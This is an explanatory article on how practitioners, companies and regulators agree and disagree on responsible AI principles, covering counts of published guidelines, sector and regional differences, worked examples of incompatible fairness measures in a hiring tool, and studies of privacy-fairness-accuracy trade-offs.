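# Agreement and disagreement on responsible AI principles among practitioners, companies and regulators

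## What responsible AI principles are and what it means to agree on them

A responsible AI principle is a general statement of how people should build or use artificial intelligence, such as "AI should be fair" or "people should know when they are dealing with an AI system." Companies, governments, international bodies and professional societies have published hundreds of lists of such principles, most of them since 2016. Some use the terms "ethical AI" or "trustworthy AI" for much the same thing. The lists look alike, but people who build AI and people who regulate it can endorse the same list and still disagree about which principle comes first, what it means, or what it requires anyone to do.

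### Three lists side by side

Three lists from 2019 show the resemblance. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, set out five principles in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions and universities helped to prepare it. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, chose seven principles. It received more than 500 comments on its draft, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) has eight. The table groups the headings from all three lists by subject. The OECD's headings are from its 2024 revision, and the longest of them is slightly shortened.

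| Subject | OECD | European Commission's expert group | Australian Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to people and planet | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Societal and environmental well-being | Human, societal and environmental wellbeing |
| Rights and human control | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values (fairness and privacy among them) | Human agency and oversight | Human-centred values |
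| Fairness | (under rights, above) | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness |
| Privacy | (under rights, above) | Privacy and data governance | Privacy protection and security |
| Safety | Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Reliability and safety |
| Openness | Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| Challenging a decision | (under transparency) | (under accountability) | Contestability |
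| Answering for results | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |

All eight subjects appear in all three lists, sometimes only in the text beneath a heading. That text differs slightly from list to list. On transparency, the OECD asks for plain information about the data and logic behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful". The European group wants the business model to be transparent too. Australia's version is mostly that people should be able to learn when an AI system significantly affects them.

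### Where the lists came from

The first wave began in earnest in 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the Asilomar principles alongside a conference. Several thousand researchers and others signed them. At about the same time, the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, issued seven principles on algorithms. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the University of Montréal and the engineers' association IEEE followed by the end of the year. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, trace the sequence into 2018, when a committee of the UK House of Lords proposed five principles and Google published its own.

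According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), most technology companies started to engage actively with responsible AI in 2018. Jessica Fjeld, who led a Harvard comparison of sets of AI principles, remembered hearing early that year about "a new set of AI principles every other day" (*Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, Berkman Klein Center, 2020). Governments followed in 2019. The European group presented its guidelines in April. In May, 42 countries, the OECD's 36 members and six others, signed up to the OECD principles (*Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, AIhub, 2019). The leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed a version drawn from the OECD text in June, and Australia published its list in November.

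Researchers and professional bodies were among the first to issue responsible AI principles, but private companies had published the most documents by 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that government agencies had issued nearly as many documents as companies, and that a political party and a federation of trade unions had also issued principles.

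To explain why so many sets of principles appeared so quickly, Jobin and colleagues point to public fears that AI would take jobs, spread bias or leave nobody accountable, to which governments responded by appointing expert committees. They also see a contest for influence, because whoever writes the principles can shape AI ethics to suit their own priorities. Companies' documents mostly promoted self-regulation to head off stricter rules, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020), which summarises an analysis of motives by Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020), in *What’s Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance*. That reading needs some caution, because when an issuer gave no reason, the analysts had to make a best guess from who wrote the document. Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company publishes principles to improve its reputation or avoid regulation without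 changing its conduct.

The speed with which the lists appeared affects how strongly their similarity supports the idea that their issuers agree. Whittlestone and colleagues could not tell whether the lists reflected a deep consensus, which many groups had reached independently, or a shallow one among groups that had read the same papers and built on each other's work. Brazil, for example, signed up to the OECD principles, and its national AI strategy follows the OECD's headings almost word for word, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of international examples shows. If one issuer worked from another's list, the similarity between their lists is weak evidence that they hold the same opinions.

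### Principles, standards, codes and laws

Suppose a company recruits in several countries, including Germany and the United States, and gets more applications than its staff can read. It adopts an AI tool that reads each application, scores the applicant and passes the highest scorers to a human recruiter. Everyone else receives a rejection.

"The tool should treat applicants fairly" is a principle. A technical standard is a much more detailed specification or procedure that an engineer can check a product against, usually from a specialist body such as the IEEE or the British Standards Institution. For the hiring tool, a standard might specify how to compare the scores of men and women, how many applications to include, and which records to keep. A voluntary code is a set of commitments an organisation chooses to make, such as running that comparison every year. A binding rule is a legal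 duty. If the law requires the comparison and the company skips it, an authority or a court can act.

Lawyers use "soft law" for published norms that no court enforces. The term covers principles, voluntary codes, and technical standards that no law or contract has made compulsory. The OECD issued its AI principles as a Recommendation. It says that Recommendations, unlike its Decisions, do not bind member countries but express a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best to follow them. Australia's principles were also voluntary, and companies including Microsoft, Telstra and two large banks signed up to test them, according to Digital Watch's *Australia releases AI ethics principles*.

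A document's title can be a poor guide to its legal force. Australia later published a "Voluntary AI Safety Standard" with ten guardrails, and in October 2025 it issued guidance that combined the guardrails and the original eight principles into six recommended practices. A document's role can also change over time. The European group turned its seven requirements into a self-assessment checklist in 2020, and the preamble to the EU's binding AI Act refers to the same guidelines. The preamble explains the law's purpose but creates no duties by itself, so the seven principles remained soft law. Whittlestone and colleagues warn that turning a principle into a standard or regulation takes more than adding detail, because principles that seem compatible on a list come into conflict in a concrete case.

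### Who counts as a practitioner

A practitioner here means anyone whose job is to build, test, manage or govern AI systems. For the hiring tool, that includes the engineers who trained the model, the product manager who decided what it should do, the researcher who tested it with recruiters and the lawyer who approved its use. A rejected applicant is not a practitioner, although the tool affects the applicant most.

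Studies define "practitioner" differently, so any claim about what practitioners believe has to be checked against who was asked. The 24 practitioners interviewed for MIT Sloan Management Review's *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice* included data scientists, engineers, lawyers, psychologists and project managers, and all of them had responsible AI as part of their job. They have presumably thought harder about principles than the average programmer. Deng and colleagues, who reviewed 161 studies of practitioners in industry, also included designers, policy analysts, ethics specialists and developers with no formal responsibility for responsible AI. They left out studies that covered only academics or developers in the public sector.

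### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose an engineer at the company, the company's lawyer and a regulator in one of the countries where it hires each write down the principles that the hiring tool should meet, and all of them write fairness, privacy and transparency. Their agreement on the names of the principles is useful, since nobody can argue about privacy with a person who has never considered it, but it is easy to reach. Whittlestone and colleagues observe that a great majority can accept a phrase like "the benefit of humanity" because it commits them to so little.

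Agreement on priority means that two parties rank principles the same way when the principles conflict. To find out whether the tool marks down applicants from an ethnic minority, the company has to know or estimate which applicants belong to one. Most applicants have not volunteered this, and asking them would create a database of very sensitive information. The engineer wants to ask because fairness comes first, but the lawyer puts privacy first and does not want to. The OECD's list cannot resolve this disagreement because the OECD does not rank its principles, which it describes as "complementary and should be considered as a whole". Some conflicts like this may be temporary. Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish strict trade-offs, where more of one value always means less of another, from tensions that exist only because of current technology or institutions. If someone found a reliable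 way to test for ethnic bias without collecting anyone's ethnicity, the engineer and the lawyer would no longer disagree on this point.

Agreement on meaning is harder to detect, since people can use the same word to mean different things. Two parties agree on what a principle means if they would give the same verdict on whether a system satisfies it. For example, the engineer might call the tool fair when a given score predicts the same job performance for women as for men, while the regulator calls it fair when it passes similar shares of women and men to the recruiter. They can then reach opposite verdicts from the same results, and it can be mathematically impossible for the company to satisfy both. The same problem arose earlier in medical ethics, where, as Whittlestone and colleagues note, the critics Clouser and Gert complained that a principle of "justice" leaves each reader to decide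 what is just.

Two parties can agree on what a principle means and still disagree about the duties it creates. They agree on duties when they accept the same required actions, the same judge of compliance and the same penalty. Suppose the engineer accepts the regulator's definition and both now find the tool unfair. The engineer may think the company should correct it and retest it in-house, while the regulator may want an outside auditor, a published result and a fine. They could also agree on the test and disagree only about who runs it. Whether or not they agree, the company faces different legal duties on hiring tools across the countries where it recruits.

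The parties do not have to reach these kinds of agreement in any particular order. A trade union and the company might both accept a yearly outside audit, the union because it expects the audit to catch discrimination and the company because it expects fewer lawsuits, while still disagreeing about what fairness is. A compromise over legislation can work the same way. So a deal on duties does not prove that anyone's values have converged, and parties who share values may still fail to reach one.

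### What different evidence can show

Counts of published documents mainly show whether organizations name the same principles, though a close reading of the text under the headings can expose differences in meaning. Mathematical results can establish that two definitions of a principle are incompatible, regardless of what anyone believes about them. Surveys are suited to studying priorities because they can force a choice, but respondents can rank fairness above profit without having to give anything up. Interviews get closer to what people mean and what they do at work, but they cover far fewer people. In the literature that Deng and colleagues reviewed, interview studies averaged 27 participants and surveys about 200. Only two of the 161 papers used controlled experiments, which can test whether a principle changes a decision.

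Public acts are the better sources for duties. Legal texts show what a legislature managed to pass, which may differ from what its members or regulators would have preferred. A signature on a joint declaration shows what a government or company is willing to support in public. A company's policy proposals indicate which duties it would accept from a regulator, or wants the regulator to think it would accept. Its conduct shows whether it follows a principle when doing so costs money or delays a product, although outsiders see only part of that conduct and often have to guess the reasons for it.

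## What the published guidelines have in common

Several research teams have counted the principles in AI guidelines from around the world, with similar results. Most guidelines mention transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy, whether a company, a government or a charity wrote them. Far fewer mention the environment or workers' rights. But when the researchers read the text under the headings, they found that issuers used the same terms to ask for different things.

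### Counting the principles

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) was an early collection of 27 sets of principles, ten of them from industry. Jobin and colleagues found 84 documents a year later. Academic databases do not index such documents, so the team began with four web pages that listed guidelines and found 27 documents there. Google searches for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", added 28. The team found another 17 by following up references, and 12 more by watching for new publications until April 2019.

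One researcher then tagged every relevant passage with a short label such as "explainability" or "equality". Of the 3,457 labels, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers sorted these into 11 groups. For instance, they put "safety", "security" and "harm" in a group called non-maleficence, the term in medical ethics for not doing harm.

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but Jobin and colleagues saw a convergence on five: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The other six each appeared in fewer than half of the documents: beneficence, or doing good (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

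Ienca and Vayena (2020), two of the three researchers, repeated the exercise for the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation. In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, they applied the same 11 groups to 116 documents. Again, no principle appeared in all of them. Transparency appeared in the most documents (101) and solidarity in the fewest (10).

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) has the largest of these collections, with 200 documents from 37 countries. The team combined two existing inventories, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more documents. Each member read a share of them, and one member then reviewed them all to keep the criteria consistent. They sorted the principles into 17 groups. The paper also summarises the 2020 comparison by Jessica Fjeld's team at Harvard, which did find one principle, fairness and non-discrimination, in every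 document, though it covered only 36.

The table gives the share of documents in each collection that mention the five leading principles. The names and exact boundaries of the groups vary between studies.

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Ienca and Vayena (116) | Fjeld's team (36) | Corrêa and colleagues (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 87% | 94% | 82.5% |
| Fairness | 81% | 84% | 100% | 75.5% |
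| Safety or avoiding harm | 71% | 72% | 81% | 78% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 68% | 97% | 67% |
| Privacy | 56% | 64% | 97% | 68.5% |

All five principles appear in more than half of the documents in each of the four collections, which is good evidence that AI guidelines usually cover them. The evidence is weaker than four separate studies would normally provide, because these studies share material. Ienca and Vayena started partly from the earlier collection of 84 and also drew on Fjeld's. The 200 documents include guidelines from Telefónica, Tieto and Sage that were already among the 84. Small differences between the columns may come from differences in how principles were counted. For example, privacy rises from 56% to 64% between the first two studies, but Ienca and Vayena had added "confidentiality" to the words that counted as privacy.

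### Different texts under the same headings

Jobin and colleagues found that the organizations issuing guidelines differed in what they took a principle to mean, why they thought it mattered, which issues or people they applied it to, and how they proposed to put it into practice.

Guidelines differ in what they mean by fairness. Some issuers write about removing bias from data, others about including a diverse range of people, and others about a person's right to challenge a decision. In the larger collection, Corrêa and colleagues contrast the Internet Society, which links fairness to economic opportunities for everyone, with New Zealand's AI Forum, which defines it as AI systems not causing unjust harm. A system could meet the New Zealand definition without creating opportunities for anyone. Counting how often the word appears doesn't explain why it has several meanings or whether anyone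 can reconcile them.

Issuers also give different reasons for the same principle. Most present transparency as a way to reduce harm, while some want it for legal reasons or to win trust, and a few connect it with democracy. They disagree too about whom to hold responsible. Various issuers name developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry, and a few would hold the AI itself accountable as if it were a person.

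How guidelines propose to put a principle into practice often varies with the type of organization that issued them. For transparency, data protection authorities and non-profits mostly propose audits, while companies mostly propose technical solutions. For a hiring tool, an audit might mean letting an outsider inspect the company's records, and a technical solution might mean software that shows which parts of an application lowered its score. Companies also differ from one another. The research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent wants AI developers to explain decisions "when appropriate". The accounting firm PwC wants them to explain the reasoning behind each decision in a way that suits each audience, including regulators and customers.

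*Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* (Ryan and Stahl, 2021) draws many practical instructions from 91 guidelines, 82 of them from the collection by Jobin and colleagues. The instructions on transparency alone take up eight sub-headings, and range from telling users that they are dealing with an AI system to letting outside auditors reproduce its decisions. But some issuers stated what developers must do, while others stated what they should do if possible. The documents ranged in length from one page to more than 266.

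Little of this literature is addressed to engineers in particular. Of the 84 documents in the collection, 24 address the issuer's own members or staff, and only three address developers or designers elsewhere. Jobin and colleagues add that it remained unclear which principles should take priority, how to settle conflicts between them and who should enforce them.

### What companies, governments and non-profits leave out

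Most studies record a principle as either present or absent. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, used a finer measure because they were looking for differences. They scored 112 documents from 2016 to mid-2019 on 25 topics, giving each topic 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was mentioned in passing and 2 if it was discussed substantially. Two people scored every document separately and then spent more than 40 hours in total settling their disagreements.

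The familiar principles still ranked near the top. The five highest-scoring topics were social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. Because the researchers drew up their own categories, this is a better check on the earlier counts than another study with the same 11 groups would be.

Companies' documents mentioned the fewest topics, an average of 12 out of 25, compared with 16.6 for public bodies and 15.5 for non-governmental organisations (NGOs), a group that here includes universities and professional associations. Part of the gap may be due to length, as company documents averaged 14 pages and public ones 39. Schiff and colleagues found that the three sectors discussed the topics they did mention in similar depth.

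Companies gave less attention than public bodies to unemployment and economic growth, and less than NGOs to accountability, misinformation, and the misuse of AI by hostile people. They gave high priority to bias, transparency and consent. Schiff and colleagues point out that a company can present several of these as problems for its engineers to fix, which leaves its business practices out of the discussion. Jobin and colleagues similarly found that companies wrote about fairness and unwanted bias much more often than about discrimination.

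Governments wrote more than any other group about growth and jobs, but they did not give correspondingly more attention to inequality or human rights. They wrote less than NGOs about manipulation, cultural sensitivity, bias, and the effect of AI on how people treat one another. Many saw AI mainly as a way to compete with other countries, and sometimes treated ethical problems as obstacles to innovation. NGOs covered the widest mix of concerns but wrote less than governments about unemployment and growth.

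The topics that scored poorly across the whole collection were cultural sensitivity, psychological effects, misinformation, relationships among people and between people and robots, and the possibility that a future AI as capable as humans could threaten humanity's existence. Most issuers that mentioned this last danger called it uncertain or unrealistic.

The sectors also wrote their documents differently. About half of the public-sector documents came out of a broad consultation, such as workshops or a public comment period, while about three quarters of the company documents came from one organisation or a small closed group. Schiff and colleagues relied on the documents themselves for this information, so they may have missed some consultations. More than half of the public-sector documents discussed how a particular law applied to AI, compared with one in three NGO documents and one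 in five company documents. The researchers consider two explanations for the differences between sectors. Companies may believe that jobs and inequality are the government's responsibility, or their documents may be partly ethics washing. The researchers could not tell from the documents which explanation is right.

Corrêa and colleagues found that the most common principle differed by sector. Transparency appeared in 89.5% of government documents, reliability in 87.5% of company documents, and fairness in 88.2% of documents from civil society groups. These are small differences in emphasis among principles that nearly everybody mentions. The differences are larger among less common topics, but a study with only five or ten categories cannot record them.

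### Regions and languages

The leading principles vary little by region. In the collection of 200 documents, the top five are the same for Europe and North America. In Asia, a combined group for doing good and avoiding harm enters the top five, appearing in 74% of documents, and accountability drops to sixth. Accountability still appears in 70% of the Asian documents, slightly more than in the collection as a whole.

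Ienca and Vayena compared documents from the Council of Europe's member countries with those from the rest of the world. Privacy and fairness varied least between the two groups. Issuers in member countries put more emphasis on trust and solidarity and less on dignity and beneficence. Of their documents, 58% explicitly supported human rights, compared with 50% elsewhere. The comparison of principles is rough because a computer program recorded a principle as present in a document if it found a single match from a list of words.

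Two countries can also expect different things of the same principle, even though a count would record both as mentioning it. In their summary of the Harvard study, Corrêa and colleagues contrast how a 2018 Chinese white paper and an Indian government discussion paper treat privacy. The Chinese paper raised the possibility of using AI to gather more information than people had agreed to share, while the Indian paper proposed making the public aware enough to give meaningful consent.

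There are few guidelines to compare from much of the world. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues found, and no African or South American country issued any. The collection of 200 has 58 documents from the United States, 11 from China, seven from Latin America and one from Africa. China's share is small even though its researchers published more papers on AI than Americans did in 2019. Guidelines on AI in healthcare follow the same pattern. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* (2024) covers eight of them, and the six national ones come from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

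Language is part of the reason. Schiff and colleagues read only documents available in English. The other teams read between five and seven languages, all European, so their collections could include a Chinese, Japanese or Arabic guideline only in translation. Jobin and colleagues' six Google search phrases were also in English.

Another reason, according to Corrêa and colleagues, is that researchers were looking for the wrong kind of document. Seventeen of the African Union's 55 member states had laws on privacy and data protection, and Mauritius had an AI strategy, but neither kind of text looks like a list of AI principles. Countries without such lists could therefore agree with the principles as easily as disagree. The counts support a claim only about wealthy countries, with some evidence from East Asia.

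### Newer documents and companies that publish nothing

These counts are getting old. Of the 200 documents in the largest collection, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, and Corrêa and colleagues first posted their results in June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Truthfulness, the principle that AI should give accurate information and not deceive people, was among the least common principles in that collection, along with labour rights and sustainability. They say the rapid growth of generative AI has made truthfulness newly urgent and left much of the guidelines' content outdated. An equally broad count of recent guidelines might well find that different principles are most common.

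The most common principles also changed over those years, which the overall ranking does not show. Fairness, reliability and dignity led in 2014, when transparency was not among the top ten. Accountability led in 2017 and transparency in 2018. Transparency's first place overall may partly reflect the large number of documents from 2018, which account for 61 of the 200.

Only 37% of 110 companies disclose responsible AI principles or guidelines, according to Just Capital's *New Research Reveals How Public Expectations on AI Are Shifting* (2026). Some of the others may have internal rules, but all the percentages above exclude companies that publish nothing. For example, the 87% of documents that mention transparency come only from organisations that chose to publish guidelines, and those organisations were probably more interested in responsible AI than the average company.

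The older collections also included few companies. Jobin and colleagues had 19 documents from private companies, and Schiff and colleagues had 26. About 48 of the 200 documents came from companies, and IBM and Microsoft together wrote nine of those. Agreement among these texts is evidence about a small group of firms, many of them large and well known, and not about the thousands of businesses that build or buy AI systems.

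### What a count can hide

A researcher who counts principles has to decide which terms to group together. Jobin and colleagues put more than a dozen terms under justice and fairness, including "equality", "accessibility", "redress" and "consistency". A company that promises disabled customers an accessible product and a regulator that demands compensation for rejected applicants would each add one to the total for fairness, though neither has endorsed the other's position. Broader groups produce higher totals. Corrêa and colleagues grouped trustworthiness with safety and reliability and found the group in 78% of guidelines, while Jobin and colleagues had earlier counted trust separately and found it in 33%.

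Two documents can fall into the same group while recommending opposite things. Most of the issuers who wrote about trust wanted to increase the public's trust in AI, but one warned against trusting AI too much, and both positions count as mentions of trust.

The documents are also not independent opinions. The collection of 84 includes two successive versions of the IEEE's guidelines and three annual reports from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. Schiff and colleagues avoided some of this repetition by keeping only the latest version of each document, but they could not remove borrowing between issuers. For example, they note that governments, including those of Spain and Malta, cited NGOs' principles and frameworks in their national AI strategies.

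Ideas also cross between regions. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (2022) examined Chinese academic papers on AI ethics and found 110 that referred to ethical guidelines. Of these, 40 cited the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, 37 mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, and 28 cited guidelines from the Chinese government. The citations show that writers in different countries had been reading the same texts, though not necessarily that they agreed with them.

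Copied lists like Brazil's are weak evidence of agreement, but a government that copies a list has at least found nothing on it that it felt obliged to remove. Formal adherence to the OECD's principles is stronger evidence.

### Whether a shared vocabulary is useful

Critics have long complained that AI principles are too vague to guide work and that most are not binding, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*. The counts support the second complaint. In the collection of 200, 98% of the documents proposed guidance without legal force and only 4.5% proposed binding rules (a document could do both). Even among government documents, fewer than one in five proposed binding rules. Only 2% of the documents included practical tools, such as a self-assessment questionnaire or a method for removing bias from a model. Only 111 of the 200 explained what their issuers meant by artificial intelligence.

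The best reply is that the lists help prepare for legislation. Ienca and Vayena wrote for a Council of Europe committee, and part of their task was to discuss how principles could become binding international rules. They argued that the five most common principles identify five priority areas for lawmakers. But they thought that before enacting the principles, legislators would have to settle what the words meant through open democratic debate, and that voluntary guidelines should not replace law in the meantime. Corrêa and colleagues hope that their 17 groups will help legislators decide what future laws should protect. They add that the number of AI-related bills in legislative records grew from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021.

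The timing fits the argument but does not prove that the lists caused the laws, since public alarm about AI could have produced both. The preamble to the EU's AI Act refers to the European group's guidelines, which is better evidence of influence. A shared vocabulary probably does help, because two governments that both have "transparency" on their agenda can start to negotiate over who must disclose what, even if they begin far apart.

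However, Ienca and Vayena warned that lawmakers who start from the popular principles could carry the lists' omissions over into binding rules. Sustainability and dignity each appeared in 20 of the 116 documents they collected. Solidarity, which covers the safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI and a fair division of the gains, appeared in ten.

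## Why one principle can support conflicting rules

The engineer and the regulator both want the hiring tool to be fair, but they measure fairness differently. They can therefore disagree about whether it is fair even if both are careful and sincere.

### One tool, two verdicts

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a technical job through the company's hiring tool. Among them, 500 men and 200 women are qualified, perhaps because fewer women had access to the training. The tool selects 500 men, 400 of them qualified, and 200 women, 160 of them qualified.

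| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 80% (400 of 500) | 80% (160 of 200) |
| Share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects | 80% (400 of 500) | 80% (160 of 200) |
| Share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |
| Share of all applicants whom the tool selects | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 20% (200 of 1,000) |

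The engineer calls the tool fair because the first two rows show that a selected woman is as likely to be qualified as a selected man, and that a qualified woman is as likely to be selected as a qualified man. The regulator looks at the last row and calls the tool unfair, because women are selected at 0.4 times the rate of men. Under the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. An unqualified woman might object to the third row, where an unqualified man is four times as likely as she is to reach a recruiter.

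Adjusting the tool to satisfy one measure leaves it failing another. If the company raises the women's figure in the third row to 20%, the tool selects 160 unqualified women alongside the 160 qualified ones. Only half of the selected women are then qualified, compared with 80% of the selected men, and the ratio of selection rates is still only 0.64. If the company instead selects 350 men and 350 women, at least 150 of those women must be unqualified, because only 200 qualified women applied. A perfect tool would select only the 500 qualified men and the 200 qualified women, and the regulator's ratio would still be 0.4.

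### The general results

These numbers illustrate a general relationship. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives a formula that links four quantities in any group. The base rate (p) is the share of the group with the property the tool is meant to detect, such as being qualified. The positive predictive value (PPV), often called precision, is the share of selected people who have the property. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the property whom the tool selects. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the property whom it misses.

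FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the men in the example, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For the women, the first term is 0.25 instead of 1, so the rate is 5%. When two groups have different base rates and a tool is equally precise for both, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate unless the precision is perfect. Even if the tool found every qualified woman, the women's false positive rate would be only 6.25% at 80% precision. To bring the men's rate down to 5% at the same precision, the tool would have to pass over 400 of the 500 qualified men.

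Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica journalists had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, supported both claims. Because 51% of the black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants, a rating that was equally precise for both groups had to have unequal error rates. If the false negative rates had also been equal, the false positive rate would, by the formula, have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which measure showed whether COMPAS was fair.

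Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the women who score 70%, 70% are qualified, and likewise for men and for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified women and qualified men have the same average score.
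- Balance for the negative class: unqualified women and unqualified men have the same average score.

A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. In the hiring example, calibrated scores add up to the number of qualified people in each group, which is 500 for the men and 200 for the women. Let x be the average score of unqualified applicants and y the average score of qualified ones, the same for both sexes. Then 500x + 500y = 500 for the men, and 800x + 200y = 200 for the women. These simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1, which are both true only when x is 0 and y is 1, so every qualified applicant scores 100% and everyone else scores zero.

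Equal base rates make it possible to meet the three conditions, but they do not guarantee it. The simplest tool that meets them gives everybody the same score, which does not help a company choose whom to hire. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved an approximate version of the theorem, in which a tool that nearly meets all three conditions must either predict almost perfectly or be used on groups whose base rates are almost equal. The theorem covers any method of scoring people, so it would still apply if the company went back to human recruiters.

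This matters less when the groups have similar shares of qualified people. If 480 of the women were qualified instead of 200, and the first two rows of the table stayed at 80%, the tool would select 18.5% of unqualified women and 20% of unqualified men. It would select 48% of women and 50% of men overall, so the engineer and the regulator would have little to disagree about.

They might also disagree about the base rates. Records of reoffending usually count new arrests, so if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the records exaggerate the difference between the groups. In hiring, "qualified" might mean rated well by a manager who favours men. Someone who distrusts those ratings has a reason to reject the engineer's 80% figures.

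The best measure of fairness can also depend on how it is used. Chouldechova thinks that equal selection rates suit hiring and university admissions but are hard to justify for predicting reoffending, and describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, "not a statistical one". The law does not remove the need to choose a measure. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond incompatibility* that decision makers have to ensure that their procedures do not discriminate, even though widely used measures of fairness are incompatible under realistic assumptions.

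### When one principle gets in the way of another

The company needs to know each applicant's sex to fill in the table, and that is enough for the overall selection rates. For the first row, it also needs evidence of how well the selected applicants can do the job. For the second and third rows, it also needs this evidence about the applicants it rejected, and it usually has to estimate it. A more thorough test for bias can therefore mean collecting more personal data, which brings back the dispute between the engineer and the lawyer over asking for applicants' ethnicity.

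Protecting privacy can also make a model less fair. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a particular person's data went into the model. This technique can amplify biases in the data, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025), which looks for conflicts between every pair of five goals (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and measuring uncertainty). One likely reason is that noise does the most damage where the model has few examples to learn from, as it often does for minorities.

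Accuracy and explanation can conflict too. In *Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) warn developers that making a system more accurate may make it harder to explain. Whittlestone and colleagues discuss this conflict in relation to the House of Lords committee's statement that it was unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Read strictly, this could rule out a program that diagnoses illness better than doctors do. Whittlestone and colleagues think everyone who uses such a program might reasonably agree that it was worth having without a full explanation.

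They also describe tensions that involve principles further down the usual lists. Personalised services are convenient, but treating everyone differently may weaken solidarity between citizens. Automation saves people from dull work but may also take away skills they value. For strict trade-offs, they recommend a political decision with extensive public involvement, because a cost-benefit calculation can hide value judgements. Where the conflict comes only from the limits of current technology, society can fund research and delay using the technology, although patients go without the better diagnosis in the meantime.

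### How large the measured trade-offs are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the AI field, lists these conflicts among its main findings. It states that in recent studies, training techniques meant to improve one dimension of responsible AI "consistently degraded others". The results of the three studies it describes are more mixed.

Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) ran the most direct test in *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*. They trained image classifiers on four sets of face data and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. According to Stanford HAI, differential privacy improved privacy on all four datasets but reduced explainability, fairness and accuracy, with accuracy falling by as much as 33 percentage points in some set-ups. Training for fairness worked only on the dataset with the greatest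 demographic imbalance, and it reduced explainability and robustness on all four. Training for robustness had much milder side effects. Showing the models more varied images also improved explainability and accuracy, with only minor losses in privacy and fairness. No method improved all four dimensions.

The second study, by Cecchini and colleagues (2024), scored 11 finished language models, and none was best at everything. GPT-4 came first for robustness and accuracy, while Llama 2 7B was the best at avoiding toxic output, with 0.98 out of 1. Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 for avoiding toxic output. The companies trained their models differently in many other ways, so these scores can't show whether making a model more robust makes it more toxic. The three models named here also date from 2023.

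*Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Wasif et al., 2025) studied a method that lets several hospitals train a shared model by exchanging only model updates, not patients' records. According to Stanford HAI, stronger differential privacy, which adds noise, lowered accuracy in identifying Alzheimer's disease by 14.8 percentage points. Large hospitals could tolerate the noise, but missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data. Two methods that used encryption instead of noise kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power.

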